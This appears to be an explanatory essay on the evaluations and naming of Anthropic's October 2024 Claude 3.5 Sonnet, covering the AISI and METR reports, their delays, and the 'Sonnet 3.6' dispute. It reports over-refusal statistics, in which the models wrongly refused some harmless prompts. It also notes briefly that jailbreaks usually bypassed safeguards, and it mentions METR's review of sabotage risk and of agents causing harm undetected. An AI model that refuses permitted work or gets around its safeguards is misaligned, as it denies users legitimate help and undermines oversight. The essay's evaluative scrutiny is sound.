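The questions behind the published biology results deal with ordinary research. US AISI and UK AISI noted that they had not measured knowledge of biological weapons or help with unequivocally risky activities. UK AISI also tested the model's biology skills but withheld its findings and did not explain why in the report. Outsiders can therefore learn little from the public results about the CBRN risks that Anthropic's classification was supposed to rule out.

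Both institutes found that jailbreaks could usually get around the safeguards they tested, as earlier research had found with other companies' models. They cautioned that this result alone could not determine the model's risk. The result is consistent with Anthropic's ASL-2 argument, which rests on the model's abilities rather than its refusals. But it makes the missing capability scores more important, since refusals could not be relied on to stop people from using a dangerous ability.

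US AISI and UK AISI wrote that readers should not treat their results as an indication of whether the October model was safe or appropriate to release. They called their findings preliminary and expected users to discover ways of getting more out of the model than the testers had. Their report is good evidence that the model was only modestly ahead of models already on the market in the areas tested, but it can't confirm that the model was below Anthropic's thresholds, which the institutes did not discuss.

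### METR's tests and the delays

In *METR Updates & Research Directions*, a talk dated 24 October 2024, two days after the October release, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said METR wanted tests of autonomy in which higher scores correspond to greater danger. METR also wanted to be able to say at which score a developer needs protective measures (Barnes, 2024). Anthropic had left out this second kind of information.

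Barnes also showed preliminary results for the October model on tasks resembling frontier model development. METR added twists to stop models from reciting a standard solution. One task, for example, was to build a language model without division or exponentiation. For comparison, METR had collected about 44 days' worth of attempts by human experts.

METR's full report on the October model, which also covered o1, came out on 31 January 2025. The following month, METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) ranked DeepSeek-V3 level with the June model on dangerous autonomous capabilities, and below both the October model and o1. This ranking agrees with Anthropic's statement that the October model was more capable than the June model in this area, but it does not show how close either model was to ASL-3.

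The dates in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* and in the institutes' summary show how long the public had to wait.

| Report | Model tested | Published | Days after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | June model | 30 October 2024 | 132 |
| US AISI and UK AISI | October model | 19 November 2024 | 28 |
| METR | October model | 31 January 2025 | 101 |

When Anthropic released the October model, METR announced that it had completed a pre-deployment assessment and would share its report soon. Barnes's talk confirms that some results already existed. The institutes had given Anthropic their findings before the release, so the company could use them even though they were published later. But on the day of each release, Anthropic's summary was the only detailed safety account available to customers and critics.

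### Later system cards and deeper access

Anthropic returned to full-length reports with the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and has continued to publish them for later major models. This resolved the complaint about brevity, but some complaints about evidence remained. In 2025 Stein-Perlman argued that the evaluation reports of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly failed to support the companies' safety claims. He said the companies now published many results but often didn't explain why strong scores on dangerous-capability tests were still compatible with safety. This criticism is more demanding than the one he made in June 2024, because scores and thresholds help outsiders only if the developer also gives good reasons for the thresholds.

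Some evaluators have also received much more than query access to a model. For a review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, METR received the unredacted report and an unredacted draft of an internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. Anthropic also answered METR's questions in writing and let it interview key employees. The June 2024 addendum, by comparison, covered METR's work in one sentence.

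The partnership continued in 2026, and METR published a report on Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. METR accepts access and free model use from developers but no payment. It now proposes to also examine activity inside the companies, including incidents involving their own AI agents, whether those agents could cause serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up the development of new models. Much of the evidence for such reviews is confidential. In its sabotage review, METR tried to mark the conclusions that drew on nonpublic material, so readers can see where they are relying on METR's judgement, though they can't check the material themselves.

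## Why did two different models share one name, and what did that cause?

Anthropic called the October model an upgrade and kept the public name Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also kept the April 2024 knowledge cutoff and the price, which was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens according to the programmer Simon Willison's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025). But in its October addendum, Anthropic introduced the upgrade as one of "two new models", alongside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported different scores for it on almost every test. The addendum gives no reason for keeping the old name. The reasons on record come from an employee's posts in October and an interview with Amodei in November.

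### Two sets of scores under one name

| Test | What the score counts | June model | October model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems solved | 33.4% | 49.0% |
| TAU-bench, retail | Simulated shop customers' cases solved | 62.6% | 69.2% |
| TAU-bench, airline | Simulated airline customers' cases solved | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| DocVQA | Questions about documents answered | 95.2% | 94.2% |
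| Wildchat, toxic prompts | Correct refusals (higher is better) | 96.4% | 89.2% |
| Wildchat, harmless prompts | Wrong refusals (lower is better) | 11.0% | 5.3% |
| XSTest | Wrong refusals (lower is better) | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the October version scored 49.0%, so a reference to "Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score" could mean either. The problems in this test are real issues, such as crash reports, from popular open-source Python projects. A model might write a script to reproduce a crash, then search and edit the project's code to try to fix the fault. The score is the share of problems for which the finished code passes hidden tests taken from the project's own fix. The gap of 15.6 points between the two versions is larger than the 11.2 points between the June version and Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic had given different names.

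The shared name could also mislead a business comparing refusal rates to choose a model for its customers. On Wildchat, the June model refused more toxic requests than the October model, but also about twice as many harmless ones. Anyone who combined the June model's 96.4% refusal rate on toxic prompts with the October model's 5.3% on harmless ones would have a pair of scores that neither model achieved.

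The change was less obvious in ordinary conversation. When Anthropic asked people to compare the two models, they preferred the October model 61% of the time for work on documents and 58% for creative writing, but only 52% for coding. They slightly preferred the June model on harmlessness and in languages other than English. Scores on outside tests also changed unevenly. Epoch AI lists the June model at 28% and the October model at 41% on SimpleBench, a reasoning test, but on GPQA Diamond, a science test, the score rose only from 54% to 55%.

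Anthropic used the name inconsistently on the day of the October release. In the addendum's tables, "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" means the June model and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)" means the October model. In the launch announcement, Anthropic called the October model just "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" when reporting its 14.9% score on OSWorld, a computer-use test. A reader who took one figure from each document could easily have attributed both to the same model.

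### Yudkowsky's objection and Anthropic's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, objected as soon as the October model came out. In an exchange with Anthropic employee Sam McAllister, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Yudkowsky asked why Anthropic would release a substantially different model without renaming it "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" or almost anything else. He suspected that AI companies disliked efforts to think clearly about AI.

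He also assumed that Anthropic was moving customers to the new model automatically, and he disapproved because this would change how their systems behaved and give them no way to ask for a delay. If Anthropic was going to do it anyway, he suggested calling the new model 3.5.1 in public while letting programs request only "3.5". Customers would still get the upgrade automatically, but everyone could tell which model they were discussing.

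McAllister conceded that it was "not a perfect name", but explained that a program that requested the June model by its dated name would keep getting it. In Anthropic's programming interface (API), the June model was claude-3-5-sonnet-20240620 and the October model was claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022. Developers who wanted automatic upgrades could request claude-3-5-sonnet-latest.

McAllister said that 3.5 had already been a poor choice of public name and that Anthropic didn't want to add "another confusing decimal" for an upgraded model. He thought that people would have had a similar argument over 3.5.1 or 3.75, and that Anthropic would return to proper names when the time was right for new models.

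Yudkowsky accepted that this was better than the worst case, but asked again why Anthropic hadn't called the model 3.5.1. The upgrade had no official name, so people who wanted to discuss it had to invent their own terms. Mowshowitz recorded no further answer from McAllister.

The dated names did help developers who used the API directly. Nearcyan, a pseudonymous early user, found that his agents were better at buying things for him on the June model, because Anthropic had trained the October model to resist purchases more strongly. The dated name let a developer with a product like that stay with the June model. Researchers could also use the dated names to record exactly which model they had tested.

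Dated model IDs helped much less for people who used Claude through an app, read about its scores or discussed it with friends. Someone comparing two test results needs the published names to differ, and few writers will put claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022 in a headline.

McAllister's point about decimals is also weak. People might well have argued over whether 3.5.1 was too small a step or 3.75 too large, but either number would have distinguished the new model from the old one.

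Mowshowitz, who had told Anthropic to "stop it", was willing to compromise if the next major update was Claude 4.0 and companies then used normal version numbers. He cited Meta's Llama 3.2 as an example of sensible naming. He doubted that Anthropic had kept the old number to draw attention away from computer use, which was still unfinished, though he thought this might have been a consideration.

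### The nicknames and the word "upgrade"

Mowshowitz called the October model "Claude 3.5.1" in his post. Many others settled on "3.6", one of the names Yudkowsky had suggested. The nicknames let people who knew them tell the two models apart, but someone who knew the October model only by Anthropic's name could reasonably take "3.6" for a separate release.

The name "3.5" was still ambiguous when Anthropic released its next Sonnet model. *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7* (2025) collects early reactions to that model. One user found it slightly worse than "3.5" on his own tests but didn't specify which 3.5 he meant. Another preferred talking to "sonnet 3.5 (New)", and others compared the new model with "3.6". Mowshowitz, who compiled the reactions, put "3.6" in brackets in one quotation, apparently to replace what the user had written.

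Janus, a pseudonymous writer who studies the personalities of language models, instead objected to calling the October model an upgrade. Janus thought the term was "misleading and disturbing", even though the model was more capable and Janus expected to like it. To Janus, an upgrade would mean that Anthropic had "fixed" the June model, destroying much of its personality. Janus didn't think this was quite what had happened and saw the two models as closely related forks.

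Janus relied mostly on impressions. The two models drew pictures out of text characters in a very similar style, which suggested to Janus that they were mostly the same mind. But the October model seemed less sensitive, less of a perfectionist and more willing to take on roles. Janus also passed on another user's observation that it refused much less often, which fits the Wildchat results. A new version number would not have resolved Janus's objection, since Anthropic could have called the model 3.6 and still described it as an upgrade.

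Mowshowitz found this worry bizarre and conceptually confused, partly because the June model was still available to anyone through the API. That is a good answer to the fear that Anthropic had destroyed the June model, but it doesn't settle how the two models were related, which Anthropic did not explain in the addendum. When an interviewer asked Amodei in November what had made the new Sonnet better at programming, he said the improvement was "across the board", in both pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) and post-training. This suggests that Anthropic did more than adjust the finished June model, but Amodei was too vague to confirm Janus's idea of a fork.

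### Labels in evaluations and code editors

Evaluators immediately had to tell the two models apart. In her talk two days after the October release, Barnes paused while presenting a graph to ask, "Anthropic, could you please fix your naming schemes?" She said the names had made labelling her graphs very confusing.

The labels mattered because she was using the two models to make opposite points. To reassure people, she would show a graph of the June model, whose results levelled off while human experts kept improving. To frighten them, she would show a graph of the October model, for which she split the eight hours into separate 30-minute attempts and kept the best result. Splitting the time helped the October model more than the June model, and without it their results were not very different. A viewer who confused the labels could have misjudged how much the newer model had improved.

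In their joint technical report, US AISI and UK AISI defined "Sonnet 3.5 (new)" and "Sonnet 3.5 (old)" by their names in Anthropic's API. They gave the October model's release date as 22 October in the introduction but 10 October in the list of models. The API name, which ends in 20241022, makes clear which model they meant. They also identified OpenAI's GPT-4o by date, as the version released on 6 August 2024. OpenAI had first released GPT-4o in May, so it too had released a new version under an old name.

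METR used nearly the same labels in its DeepSeek-V3 report, "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Old)" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)". The report ranked DeepSeek-V3 level with one and below the other, which would have looked like a contradiction without the words in brackets. Readers of METR's earlier report on the June model also needed to know which model it covered, because METR published it eight days after the October release, when many people would have assumed that "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" meant the newer model.

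The name "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)" also went out of date when Anthropic released a newer Sonnet model less than two weeks after the DeepSeek-V3 report. Epoch AI avoided this problem by putting the release month in the name, as in "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024)".

Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, listed both a plain Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version with the October date. A new subscriber asked which was the latest and was told that both names led to the same model. Another user who had tried both disagreed, saying the dated version gave better answers but couldn't read images. One person's impression is weak evidence that the models differed, and the editor's own settings might explain the missing image support. But the confusion shows a limit of McAllister's answer, since a date helps users of a third-party product only if they also know which model the undated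 name refers to.

### What Amodei said about the name

In a November 2024 podcast interview (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Lex Fridman asked why Anthropic had updated the model's date instead of calling it Sonnet 3.6, as many people already did. Amodei answered that naming had been easier a year earlier, when pre-training was most of the work. A company could train models of several sizes together, name them as a family and then start on the next generation. He said this began to work less well when some sizes took much longer to train than others. A company might also find a quick way to improve pre-training and get a better model of the same size and shape as the last one.

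Amodei added that models, unlike software versions, don't improve along a single line, because each one trades off speed, cost and ability differently. He said every AI company had struggled with names and none had found a good system.

This explains why Anthropic found it hard to choose a number that would indicate to customers what kind of improvement to expect, but it is a poor reason for reusing one. Customers can use version numbers to distinguish two models even if the numbers don't show how the company trained them.

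Fridman pressed the point, saying that the new model felt different to use and that the shared name made it hard to talk about. Amodei agreed that benchmarks miss many properties of a model, such as whether it seems warm or brusque. He returned to the name only when answering a later question about whether Claude had secretly become worse, conceding, "I agree we should have had a better name", and saying that it was clunky to refer to the model.

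Amodei's answer to that later question is also relevant to Yudkowsky's worry about silent changes. He said Anthropic had never changed a model's weights without telling anyone. But he described a partial exception, in which Anthropic tested the October model on a fraction of users for a day or two before its release. Some of those users commented that Claude had become much better.

### Claude 3.7 and the later names

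Amodei expected Claude 4 to follow 3.5 in the normal course of business, but he would not commit to the name. On 24 February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, going back to decimals four months after McAllister had argued against adding one for the October model.

Willison wrote that day that Anthropic had skipped "Claude 3.6" because users had already adopted that name for the October model. He cited no statement from Anthropic, and the company does not appear to have given a reason publicly. Fridman had mentioned the nickname to Amodei, but that doesn't establish why Anthropic chose 3.7.

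Anthropic named its next Sonnet model 3.7, which left "3.6" free for the October model. In *Time to Welcome Claude 3.7*, Mowshowitz called 3.7 "an excellent choice" and said he would call the October model "Sonnet 3.6" from then on, instead of his own "3.5.1".

Anthropic has since changed its API names as well. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, the full names of models before the 4.6 generation include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Some also have a short form, such as claude-sonnet-4-5, which points to the most recent dated version. From the 4.6 generation on, the names have no date. A name such as claude-sonnet-4-6 always refers to one fixed model, and an updated model gets a new name.

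The new format consists only of a model's name and version number, so Anthropic could no longer release two models that shared both without breaking its own rule. One drawback is that claude-sonnet-4-5 and claude-sonnet-4-6 look alike, but only the short 4.5 name can move to a newer version. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that the newer names point to the latest version. It also warns that behaviour can still change slightly under a fixed name, because it may update the systems around a model, including its safety filters.
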